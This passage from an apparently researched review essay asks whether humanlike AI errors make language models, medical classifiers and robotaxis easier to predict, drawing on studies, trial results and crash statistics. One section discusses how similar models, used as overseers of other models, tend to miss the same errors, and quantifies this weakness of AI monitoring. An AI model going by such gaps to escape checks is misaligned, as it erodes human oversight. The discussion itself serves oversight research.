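| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
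| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The ranking at 99% is weak evidence for this, because all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and is roughly 1 minus the average chance of success that people gave the model on those questions. That average was slightly over 60% for every model, and only one or two percentage points higher for GPT-4 than for Alpaca. Each score also comes from a sample of only 500 pairs of questions, and people's beliefs were simulated. BERT predicted whether a belief would change, and the researchers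 estimated the new belief from survey averages.

GPT-4 may have led at 50% mainly because it was accurate, so its lead may not mean that people understood it better, either. Someone who gave every question a 60% chance of a correct answer, with no idea which ones a model would get right, would score 0.56 when predicting a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.48 when predicting one that is right 40% of the time.

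### Whether models fail on what people find hard

A user who has seen none of a model's answers can still judge how hard a question looks. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well such judgments predict a model's errors. They collected about 4.2 million answers from 32 models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released from 2020 to 2023. The questions covered sums, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of how often an average person would fail.

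The models did worse on questions that people considered harder, with high correlations in almost every case. But they also failed on easy questions. The paper reports that no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Science was the only area where it came close to being reliable on easier questions, with almost perfect results up to medium difficulty.

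Zhou and colleagues looked for a property they call *difficulty concordance*. A perfectly concordant model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. This is much more useful to a forecaster than a tendency to do worse on hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of the easier half of a test right and 50% of the harder half, or 70% overall. A forecaster who ignores difficulty has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and one who knows which half each question comes from has an expected score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. If the model had the same overall accuracy but were perfectly concordant, a forecaster who knew the cutoff would get a perfect score of zero.

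Such a model would not really be humanlike. Its errors would be more orderly than any person's, since people sometimes get even easy sums wrong. A model with fully humanlike errors would therefore still make some unpredictable mistakes on easy questions, though perhaps fewer than these models made.

The early models often gave no real answer, so users could at least see that the models had failed. Later models, trained to follow instructions, more often gave plausible wrong answers. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, and models did not reliably avoid hard questions more often than easy ones.

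In a second study, people checked the models' answers and could say they were unsure. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could see were hard. The models and the people checking them both made few enough mistakes to create a safe zone only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are a special case because anyone can check the letters.

A person who can't solve a problem may correctly predict that a model will struggle with it, yet be unable to tell whether the model's answer is wrong. Illusions pose the same difficulty for users. Making the model's failures more humanlike would help people predict them but not detect them, and could even concentrate errors where users are least able to notice them.

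### Tests on newer models

Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, and Zhou and colleagues excluded systems that used external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. In an addendum, Zhou and colleagues gave examples of similar failures in four further models, including o1-preview, a 2024 model that reasons at length before answering. It unscrambled a 19-letter anagram of "electroluminescence", but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which has the wrong letters, instead of "yummy". These are selected examples, so we can't infer from them how often such failures occurred.

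Later work suggests that human judgments of difficulty remain useful. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as easier and more feasible to predict. The models' stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones in this way. However, the experts knew much more than a typical user, and predicting experiments is unlike most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

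Other studies give reasons not to generalize from a single success. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied greatly between tasks built from the same dataset, and that expertise in a subject did not explain the variation. For example, a model might predict one survey item well and another badly. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) tested twelve models three times each on the same task. Several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another, so one success did not guarantee another, even on the same task.

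The tasks that are hard for models also seem to differ from those that are hard for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used models' internal activity to predict their success in mathematics and coding, and found signals of difficulty that differed systematically from human judgments. A statistical forecaster might use these signals even though a user can't see them. Asking the model to predict its own success is less certain to help. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every tested model overestimated its chances on coding tasks, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve.

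These results mostly concern forecasts people made before seeing an answer. They don't show whether people have become better at noticing wrong answers, which may be harder now if the remaining errors are subtler.

### Learning an unfamiliar pattern of errors

Users usually see more than one answer, and with practice they might learn a pattern they would never have guessed. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance*, tested this with a game set on an assembly line. An AI system called Marvin advised workers on whether each object was defective. Workers could accept the advice or press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, and accepting bad advice cost 16 cents.

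If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting its advice earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 80%. The game decided at random which objects were defective, so workers had no way to tell and could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

Marvin's errors followed arbitrary rules. In one version, it was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. No human inspector would fail this way, but workers gradually learned such rules from the feedback after each decision. One worker at first distrusted small red circles. She was then surprised by errors on small blue ones, and eventually worked out that color didn't matter. Most of her mistakes came before about the 45th object.

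Workers learned simple rules more easily. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible rules to consider. Bansal and colleagues conclude that two systems with the same accuracy can produce different results for their users, depending on how simple and consistent the systems' errors are.

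The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. Workers still improved when Marvin was wrong about only 70 or 85% of the objects covered by the rule, as long as it was always right about the rest. When it was wrong about 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the others, they barely improved, and only about half of the workers made the best choice.

The payments may partly explain this last result. A worker who knew the rule perfectly would earn an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent by accepting Marvin's advice on an object outside the rule, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always right about such objects. Some workers may have learned the rule but decided that accepting the advice wasn't worth the risk. The study had only 25 workers in each condition, and the researchers removed the worst-performing quarter, so the results may overstate how easily people learn.

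The experiment is still good evidence that predictability does not require humanlike generalization. The predictors were ordinary people with no technical knowledge of the system, and they needed a simple rule and quick feedback. This suggests that people other than engineers with test records can sometimes predict a machine whose errors are unlike ours.

But the workers were learning about a small and stable set of objects. The experiment did not test whether they could predict what Marvin would do with a new kind of object, and the worker who began with small red circles generalized too narrowly at first. Practice is a weaker substitute for humanlikeness with a chatbot, because the questions people ask it vary in far more ways than color, size and shape, and users may never find out that an answer was wrong.

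Learning how a system behaves seems worthwhile when people can do it. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier research in which people who understood an AI more accurately tended to perform better with it and find the interaction more satisfying.

People who understand an AI system's strange error can sometimes prevent it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which researchers deliberately gave AI players odd weaknesses. One AI player stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the user had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this could position their own units to draw enemies out of that area, so that the AI kept fighting. The paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI might make a better teammate than a more capable one.

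Developers can spare users some of this learning by telling them where a system fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases. This works only for weaknesses the developers have found, so it is least useful in situations nobody has tested.

People's knowledge of where a system fails can also go out of date. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues report that an update that makes a system more accurate overall but changes where it fails can make the team of person and machine perform worse, because people continue to trust the system on cases it used to get right. If every version made the same humanlike errors, users wouldn't have to learn a new pattern after each update. Developers could get the same benefit by keeping an unfamiliar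 but simple pattern fixed.

### Comparing humanlike and unfamiliar errors directly

The best way to test whether humanlike errors make an AI system easier to predict would be to give people two equally accurate systems, one with more humanlike errors, and measure how well they predict each system's successes and failures. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. Two experiments come close to this test, but each lacks an important part of it.

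Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at drawing ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. The experiment placed the failures on the simplest diagrams for some participants, a less humanlike pattern, and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

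More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents for one, three and five errors. But it made no significant difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones. The researchers had expected a larger gap because they thought failures on easy tasks would make the tool seem less predictable.

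Their explanation is that both patterns were about equally easy to notice, since each depended only on how complex the diagram was. They distinguish between whether a system's abilities match what people expect and how clearly people can see those abilities. Neither requires the system to be humanlike, and they too give the calculator as an example.

This fits the results of the assembly-line game, but it doesn't show that people predicted both kinds of error equally well. A participant who was indifferent to risk and thought the tool had a 90% chance of success would bid 45 cents, but the average bid after one failure in ten was 27 cents. A low bid could reflect a dislike of gambling, or participants' doubts about their own writing, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves. Participants also predicted whether the tool would succeed on each of the first ten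 diagrams, earning 10 cents for each correct prediction, but the paper analyzes the bids and does not report how accurate these predictions were.

The type of error also seemed to matter to some people. Failures on easy diagrams lowered participants' general expectations of AI slightly more than other failures did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five failures bid less when the failures were on easy diagrams. This second difference comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a new test. If it holds up, people with little idea of what AI can do may rely more on comparisons with human ability.

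Vafa and colleagues measured forecasts in a small additional study of chemistry questions and logic puzzles. Participants saw an answer to one question and estimated the chance that whoever gave it would answer another correctly. They knew that some answers came from people and others from language models, but not which. Across 585 pairs of questions, their forecasts were better calibrated for people. When participants were confident of a right answer, people gave one more often than models did, and when participants expected a wrong answer, people were also wrong more often.

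People didn't know who was answering, so their attitudes toward AI can't easily explain the difference. This makes the study some of the best evidence that humanlikeness helps an untrained forecaster. But it covered only two tasks, and the human answers came from 15 people. It also compared humans with machines, which differ in other ways, including accuracy, rather than making one machine more humanlike.

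The two experiments are compatible. Humanlike errors may help most when someone has seen only one answer and must guess about the next, and may matter less after ten examples that reveal a simple pattern. Researchers could test this by varying how humanlike the errors are and how many examples people see, and scoring the forecasts.

### Systems that sound human

A system can talk like a person but make different kinds of errors. Anthis and colleagues note that the humanlikeness of robots, synthetic voices and on-screen characters affects what people expect of them, and that conversation makes people more likely to see a system as humanlike. A user who interprets a chatbot's manner as they would a person's might take a fluent explanation as a sign of knowledge and expect the chatbot to admit when it is unsure. If its errors differ from a person's, both inferences could make the user overconfident.

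Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this worry. Training models to be more helpful replaced many useless replies with plausible mistakes, and people often failed to notice mistakes. Zhou and colleagues note that this kind of training has usually penalized answers that hedge or look uncertain. But the training changed the models' accuracy as well as their manner, and the researchers did not show people the same wrong answer in both a humanlike and a plain style. The results therefore show that people rely too much on wrong answers, but not how much a humanlike manner contributes.

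Researchers could test whether a chatty manner makes an AI system's mistakes harder to predict by giving two groups the same answers, mistakes included, one through a chatty assistant and the other through a plain search box. If the group using the assistant predicted the mistakes less accurately, the manner would be the cause. Developers could then try making the assistant's errors more humanlike or its manner less humanlike.

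A third approach would be to have the system say "I don't know" when it is unsure, a human habit that helps forecasters. *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025) describes work on models that do this when their estimated confidence falls below a threshold such as 80%. Moros-Daval wants to judge these refusals by the difficulty of the question as well as by overall accuracy, so that users could count on either a correct answer or a refusal when a question is easy. The model's errors wouldn't have to resemble a person's, but its confidence estimates would have to be reliable.

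## Shared and different errors in medicine, driving and other safety-critical work

People can predict a machine's errors more easily if those errors resemble human ones. In safety-critical work, though, people often have to catch the errors as well. Sweden's breast-screening program normally has two radiologists read each mammogram, because one may see a tumor that the other misses. The second reader adds little if both tend to miss the same tumors. A person and a machine with similar errors may therefore catch fewer of each other's mistakes, even if the machine's errors are easier to predict.

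### Two readers who each miss one case in ten

Suppose that a radiologist and a program each miss 10% of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same cancer only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors are correlated, the chance that both miss it is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where *p* is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055. Out of 1,000 cancers, the pair now overlooks 55 instead of 10, although neither reader has become less accurate.

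When two readers are equally accurate, ρ equals kappa, the measure of error consistency used for altered images. As ρ rises from zero, the program's misses become easier to predict from the radiologist's, but the pair overlooks more cancers. At 0.5, knowing which cancers the radiologist missed lowers the expected Brier score for forecasting the program's misses by a quarter, from 0.09 to 0.0675, and the pair overlooks 5.5 times as many cancers as an independent pair would.

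On pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, kappa was about 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between a person and the network ResNet-50. If two readers each missed 10% of cases, they would both miss 4.0% of cases with a kappa of 0.33 and 1.6% with a kappa of 0.07. The pictures are nothing like mammograms, so this calculation only illustrates how much the difference could matter.

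Different errors can also lead to more false alarms. Suppose a hospital recalls every woman whom either of two readers flags, and each reader wrongly flags 5% of healthy women. The hospital recalls 9.75% of healthy women if the readers' errors are independent, but only about 7.4% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. It needs some way to decide who is right when the readers disagree.

The calculation also assumes that the second reader examines each case afresh. A person who only checks the machine's output has to recognize its errors. This is easy when a program labels a clear road sign "birdhouse", but a checker may not know where to look for an error that no colleague has ever made. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the radiologist overlooks 55% of the program's misses. A program with stranger errors would be a better partner only if the radiologist overlooked less than 55%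 of them. We can't assume this, since people often accepted language models' wrong answers in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues.

The same problem arises when one AI system checks another, because the similarity that helps one model predict another also makes it likely to miss the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that such similarity weakens oversight. Its tests included having the language model Gemma 2 27B judge dozens of others. If two models each miss 10% of problems and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, they both miss the same 7.3%, so the second model catches only about a quarter of the first one's misses.

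### When a person and a classifier do better together

Many studies have found that people make better decisions with AI advice than without it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that this is often because the AI was more accurate than the people, who could have done well by always following it. A better reason to keep both the person and the AI is *complementarity*, in which the team does better than either would alone.

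In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) set a stricter test by asking when a person and a classifier do better together than two people or two classifiers. They distorted 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise, and 145 people sorted the resulting 4,800 pictures into 16 categories, rating their confidence as low, medium or high. Five convolutional networks, some with extra training on noisy pictures, classified the same pictures.

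Some pictures were hard for people but easy for the networks. At most one of six people recognized them, and all six had low confidence, but at least four of the five networks were right. Other pictures showed the reverse. A statistical model then combined the answers of each pair, giving more weight to confident answers and estimating how closely the two partners' underlying scores for each label were correlated. This correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. Like the correlation between errors in the mammogram example, it measures how much new information the second partner adds, although the two correlations are not the same.

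Let *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>M</sub> be the strength of the human's and the machine's signal, meaning how far the score for the right label stands out from the noise. The strength of their combined signal is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{s_H^2 + s_M^2 - 2\rho\, s_H s_M}{1-\rho^2}}$$

and the pair's accuracy rises with *r*. Steyvers and colleagues drew their predictions using correlations of 0.33 for a mixed pair, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two networks. If everyone is equally good, a mixed pair's signal is 23% stronger than a single member's, while two people gain 11% and two networks gain 8%.

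A mixed pair loses its advantage if one partner is much worse than the other. With these correlations, a mixed pair beats two people only if the machine's signal is at least about 79% as strong as a person's. If the machine is better, the person's signal must be at least about 72% as strong as the machine's for the mixed pair to beat two machines. In the experiment, too, mixed pairs did better only within a fairly narrow band of accuracy. Adding the judgment of AlexNet, the weakest network, to a person's did not always help more than adding a second person's.

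Within this band, a classifier that is less accurate than a person can still be a better partner than another person. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that AI advice should be as independent of human judgment as possible, and note that this conflicts with the aim of building models that imitate human thinking. They also found that combining answers well requires information about which partner is more likely to be right. At the highest noise level, a person and a classifier together were right 63.6% of the time when the statistical model combining their answers used only those answers, but 74.8% when it also used both partners' confidence and corrected for their biases toward certain labels.

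These results come from a statistical model that had access to both sets of answers. They show what a team could achieve, but the participants never saw the networks' answers, so the experiment didn't test whether a busy doctor would know when to overrule a network.

### What radiologists and networks look for

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) tested whether radiologists and neural networks use the same evidence by blurring mammograms. Blur removes fine detail, so a reader who relies on that detail should do worse on blurred images. Ten radiologists each read 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. For each reading, the researchers randomly chose one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Five networks judged every exam at all nine levels.

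The researchers analyzed two kinds of lesion separately. Microcalcifications are tiny deposits of calcium that look like white specks. Blur made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting them, so the researchers could not tell whether the two used different evidence. Soft tissue lesions are larger and less sharply defined. Blur made the networks worse at detecting these but did not affect the radiologists' performance. Much of the fine detail the networks used lay outside the areas radiologists had marked as most suspicious. Pooling both kinds of lesion would have hidden this difference between radiologists and networks.

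A radiologist who finds a blurred soft tissue lesion as easy to judge as a sharp one would wrongly expect the networks to perform equally well on both. This is evidence that even an expert's intuition can be wrong about when a medical AI system will fail. But engineers could fix this particular weakness once they knew about it. After training on blurred mammograms, the networks separated malignant from nonmalignant soft tissue cases equally well at every level of blur.

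Using different evidence doesn't necessarily mean missing different cancers. Makino and colleagues also did not establish whether the extra detail was a real sign of disease that radiologists have overlooked or an accident of how the images were made. They describe a skin-cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' marks on the skin with melanoma. Its rate of false alarms rose by 40% when other researchers tested it on outside data. No dermatologist would mistake ink for cancer, and one who didn't know about the association might have trouble working out why the program had flagged a lesion.

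### A randomized trial of mammography screening

MASAI is a Swedish randomized trial of AI in breast screening with more than 100,000 participants. Its final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), compared AI-supported screening with standard reading by two radiologists. The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed between a screening that did not detect them and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

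The trial had 53,043 women screened with AI support and 52,872 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each exam. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That is about 82 women compared with 93. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the trial's conclusion is that AI support was *noninferior*, meaning not worse than double reading by more than a margin set beforehand. This is a weaker claim than saying that AI support prevents interval cancers.

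The AI group did not have more false alarms. The medical reference service epocrates reports that screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, and that AI support reduced the radiologists' workload.

These results don't show whether the program and the radiologists made the same errors, because the trial compared two whole procedures. A low rate of missed cancers could mean that the program and the radiologists caught each other's errors, or that both were very accurate. For example, two readers who each miss 10% of cancers independently would together miss 1%, as would two readers who both miss the same 1%. Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of errors, because they include both tumors that went unnoticed and aggressive ones that developed after the screening (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women*, 2026).

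To measure the overlap, researchers would need to have the program and the radiologists read the same mammograms independently, then follow the women to find out who had cancer. But a hospital that adopts the Swedish procedure for similar women doesn't need this information to forecast its overall rate of interval cancers. The trial's results are a better guide to that rate than a judgment about whether the program interprets mammograms the way a radiologist does.

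### How often driverless cars crash

Driving provides even larger records. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Waymo's own researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, is the newest peer-reviewed comparison of the company's robotaxis with human drivers. They counted the crashes that Waymo had reported to the federal government over 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025. For the human baseline, they combined state records of crashes and mileage in four counties with hourly traffic volumes to calculate how often people would crash if they drove where and when Waymo's cars did.

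Time and place matter in comparing Waymo with human drivers because Waymo does much of its driving late at night in busy areas. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, human crash rates were 2.67 to 6.23 times the overall average. People who drove where and when Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as people in general, depending on the type of crash. Compared with this adjusted baseline, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was injured (95% confidence interval 77 to 88%) and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78 to 100%). Without the adjustment, the 82% figure would be between 69 and 75%. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) adds that fatal crashes are still too rare for a direct comparison.

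The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, has independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers in a study not yet peer reviewed. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people fail to report about half of all crashes. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read the descriptions of hundreds of robotaxi incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 such crashes by Waymo in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The mileage came from Waymo, since no law requires companies to publish it.

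| | Miles | How the researchers built the human baseline | Injury crashes compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon and colleagues (Waymo) | 127 million | Crash and mileage records matched by place, day and hour | 82% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues (IIHS) | About 50 million | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, not matched by hour | 81% fewer |
| Waymo's website, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives and adjusted for unreported crashes | 82% fewer |

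The similar percentages come from different human baselines. For San Francisco, Waymo's website gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS give 1.27. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, so it multiplies the reported rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. It also gives more weight to the busiest parts of the city, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. The two sources also count Waymo's own crashes differently, so the reduction in injury crashes is 90% by Waymo's count and 76% by IIHS's.

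Injury comparisons favor robotaxis partly because the cars often drive empty, so fewer people can get hurt. Nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still make mistakes that a careful driver wouldn't.

Waymo's crashes also differ in type from those of human drivers. According to Waymo's website, front-to-rear collisions account for almost half of its injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Among two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS data, other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, and Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles twice.

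Teoh and colleagues found that robotaxis were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers, although the uncertainty was large enough to include no difference. If other drivers had trouble predicting when robotaxis will brake, we might expect these crashes to be more common. The reduction was smaller than for most other types of crash, but a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind. The data therefore give little support to the idea that robotaxis are unusually hard for other drivers to predict, but they don't test it directly.

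### One scene rather than a million miles

A forecaster can use these records to predict crashes without knowing how the cars make decisions or whether they drive like people. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on its website. If that rate held and crashes were independent, we would expect 67 in the next 100 million miles, and the actual number would usually fall between about 51 and 83. A passenger on a five-mile trip would have about a 1 in 300,000 chance of being in such a crash. New software or a new city might change the rate.

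A pedestrian who steps into the road has to predict something different, which is what this particular car will do now. In October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, which was owned by General Motors. Teoh and colleagues, citing the federal road-safety regulator, write that the Cruise car dragged her and probably injured her further. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) says it dragged her 20 feet. A driver who knew someone was under the car would almost certainly stay put, so an onlooker who expected a humanlike response would have been badly wrong. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month. Outsiders couldn't calculate Cruise's crash rate either, because the company had not published its mileage.

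Other failures don't appear in crash statistics. Streetsblog points out that the IIHS comparison leaves out incidents in which Waymo's cars passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. A car that illegally passes a stopped bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the crash rate, even though it exposes children to a serious risk. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, such as when they are distracted or in a hurry. To say whether the error is humanlike, we would need to know whether the cars do it in the same circumstances as people or in ones where almost any driver would stop.

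Federal investigators are also looking into a crash in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The investigation doesn't mean the car was at fault, or that a human driver would have avoided the child.

The head of an association of state highway-safety officials, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, argues that we should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles rather than by one incident or viral video. This is a good way to decide whether a fleet is safer than human drivers on average, but an average can hide a failure that happens every time a particular scene comes up. If an unusual scene came up once in 50 million miles and Waymo's cars always injured someone in it, they would cause about five such crashes over 271 million miles, or 0.02 per million miles. The overall rate would still be far below the human one, and nobody could tell from it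 that the cars always failed in that scene.

If one human driver reacts badly to an unusual scene, we learn little about how the next driver would react. But robotaxis that run the same software are likely to react in much the same way, so after one failure, engineers have good reason to expect others in similar scenes until they change the software. The error may be easy to predict the second time even if it is quite unlike a human one. Humanlike behavior would be most useful to the people in the scene the first time, when nobody has a record of the error.

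## Predicting behavior from test results and uncertainty estimates

A self-driving car's crash record is a good guide to how it will perform on roads like those it has already driven. Defenders of humanlike generalization can accept this but argue that no such record exists for unfamiliar conditions, where people can rely only on their intuition about the system. Researchers have tested how well data can predict behavior in such conditions. Some have compared systems' results on familiar and shifted data, and others have trained separate models to predict a system's behavior on data not used to train those models.

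### Forecasting a whole test score

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, including neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbors and random forests. Each model was tested on new pictures from its training distribution and on pictures from a different distribution. Accuracy was usually lower on the second set, but models that were equally accurate on the first set usually lost about the same amount, whatever their design.

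The relationship is close to a straight line once we convert each accuracy into its *probit*, written Φ⁻¹. This is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. One of the tests used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers made later by following the same procedure. The line for these two collections is

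$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = 0.842 \times \Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) - 0.216$$

A network that gets 95% of the old pictures right has a probit of 1.645. The formula turns this into 1.169, which corresponds to 88% on the new pictures. A network at 85% drops to 74%.

Miller and colleagues note that people do about equally well on both collections. A user who imagined labeling the new pictures would therefore expect no drop, and would overestimate the first network's score by about seven points. The networks respond to the change differently from people, yet a line fitted to test results predicts their scores very well. This is good evidence that forecasting average accuracy off-distribution does not require humanlike generalization.

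The table shows how well the line fits for several kinds of change. R² is the share of the variation in models' new scores (as probits) that their old scores account for.

| Familiar pictures | New pictures | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second re-creation, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | A re-creation, ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
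| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places (models first trained on ImageNet) | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places (models trained from scratch) | 0.536 |

The line sometimes fits poorly. For one common kind of random noise, R² was only 0.44. The fit was worst when models looked for tumors in tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Accuracy on slides from the training hospitals was almost useless for predicting which models would fail at the new one. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones.

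The line can slope the wrong way, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced this reversal with handwritten digits whose color usually matched the right answer in training but less often in the test. Some training labels were also wrong, and models that fitted every label showed the reversal. Models that had clean labels, or whose training stopped early, kept to the usual line. The paper also reports a reversal on satellite images, using the dataset for which Miller and colleagues found an R² of 0.984. So a good fit in one study doesn't guarantee that the line will hold for models trained on messier data.

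Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why lines appear at all. Imagine two categories as two clouds of points centered on μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A classifier that draws a flat boundary between them, at right angles to a direction θ of length 1, has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ reverses the probit. Now let the conditions change, so that the center moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. The new accuracy is

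$$\Phi\left(\frac{\alpha\,\theta\cdot\mu + \beta\,\theta\cdot\Delta}{\gamma\sigma}\right)$$

If Δ points in a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to θ, so θ·Δ is close to zero. The new probit is then the old one multiplied by α/γ, so the relationship between them is linear. But if someone who knows θ chooses Δ to do the most damage, θ·Δ can be large and the linear relationship no longer holds. The forecast works in this model because the change in conditions is unrelated to the classifier's particular weaknesses.

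### Forecasting without labels

Fitting such a line requires the right answers for some of the new data, and anyone who has them can simply test the system. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Agreement-on-the-Line* by measuring how often two networks give the same answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks did too, and the two lines were almost the same.

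For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. Using only this line, a forecaster would expect the network with 95% ordinary accuracy to get 88.6% of the new pictures right, less than one percentage point above the forecast from the accuracy line.

Across eight datasets where accuracy followed a line, the researchers' best method had an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. (The paper claims at most 2 points, but its own results for CIFAR-10.2 are worse.) On the tumor slides and wildlife pictures, where accuracy didn't follow a line, the average error was about 5 points. A forecaster can check whether to trust the forecast without labels, because agreement between networks stops following a line when accuracy does.

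The two lines matched only for neural networks. In other families of models, such as random forests, agreement could follow a different line that gave the wrong forecast. The method also needs a sample of the new inputs, so a hospital could use it on slides it has collected but not yet diagnosed, but nobody could use it for a scene that hasn't been recorded.

### Forecasting individual answers

Neither line predicts which pictures a network will get wrong. Forecasting the same average for every item gives an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance at ranking successes above failures.

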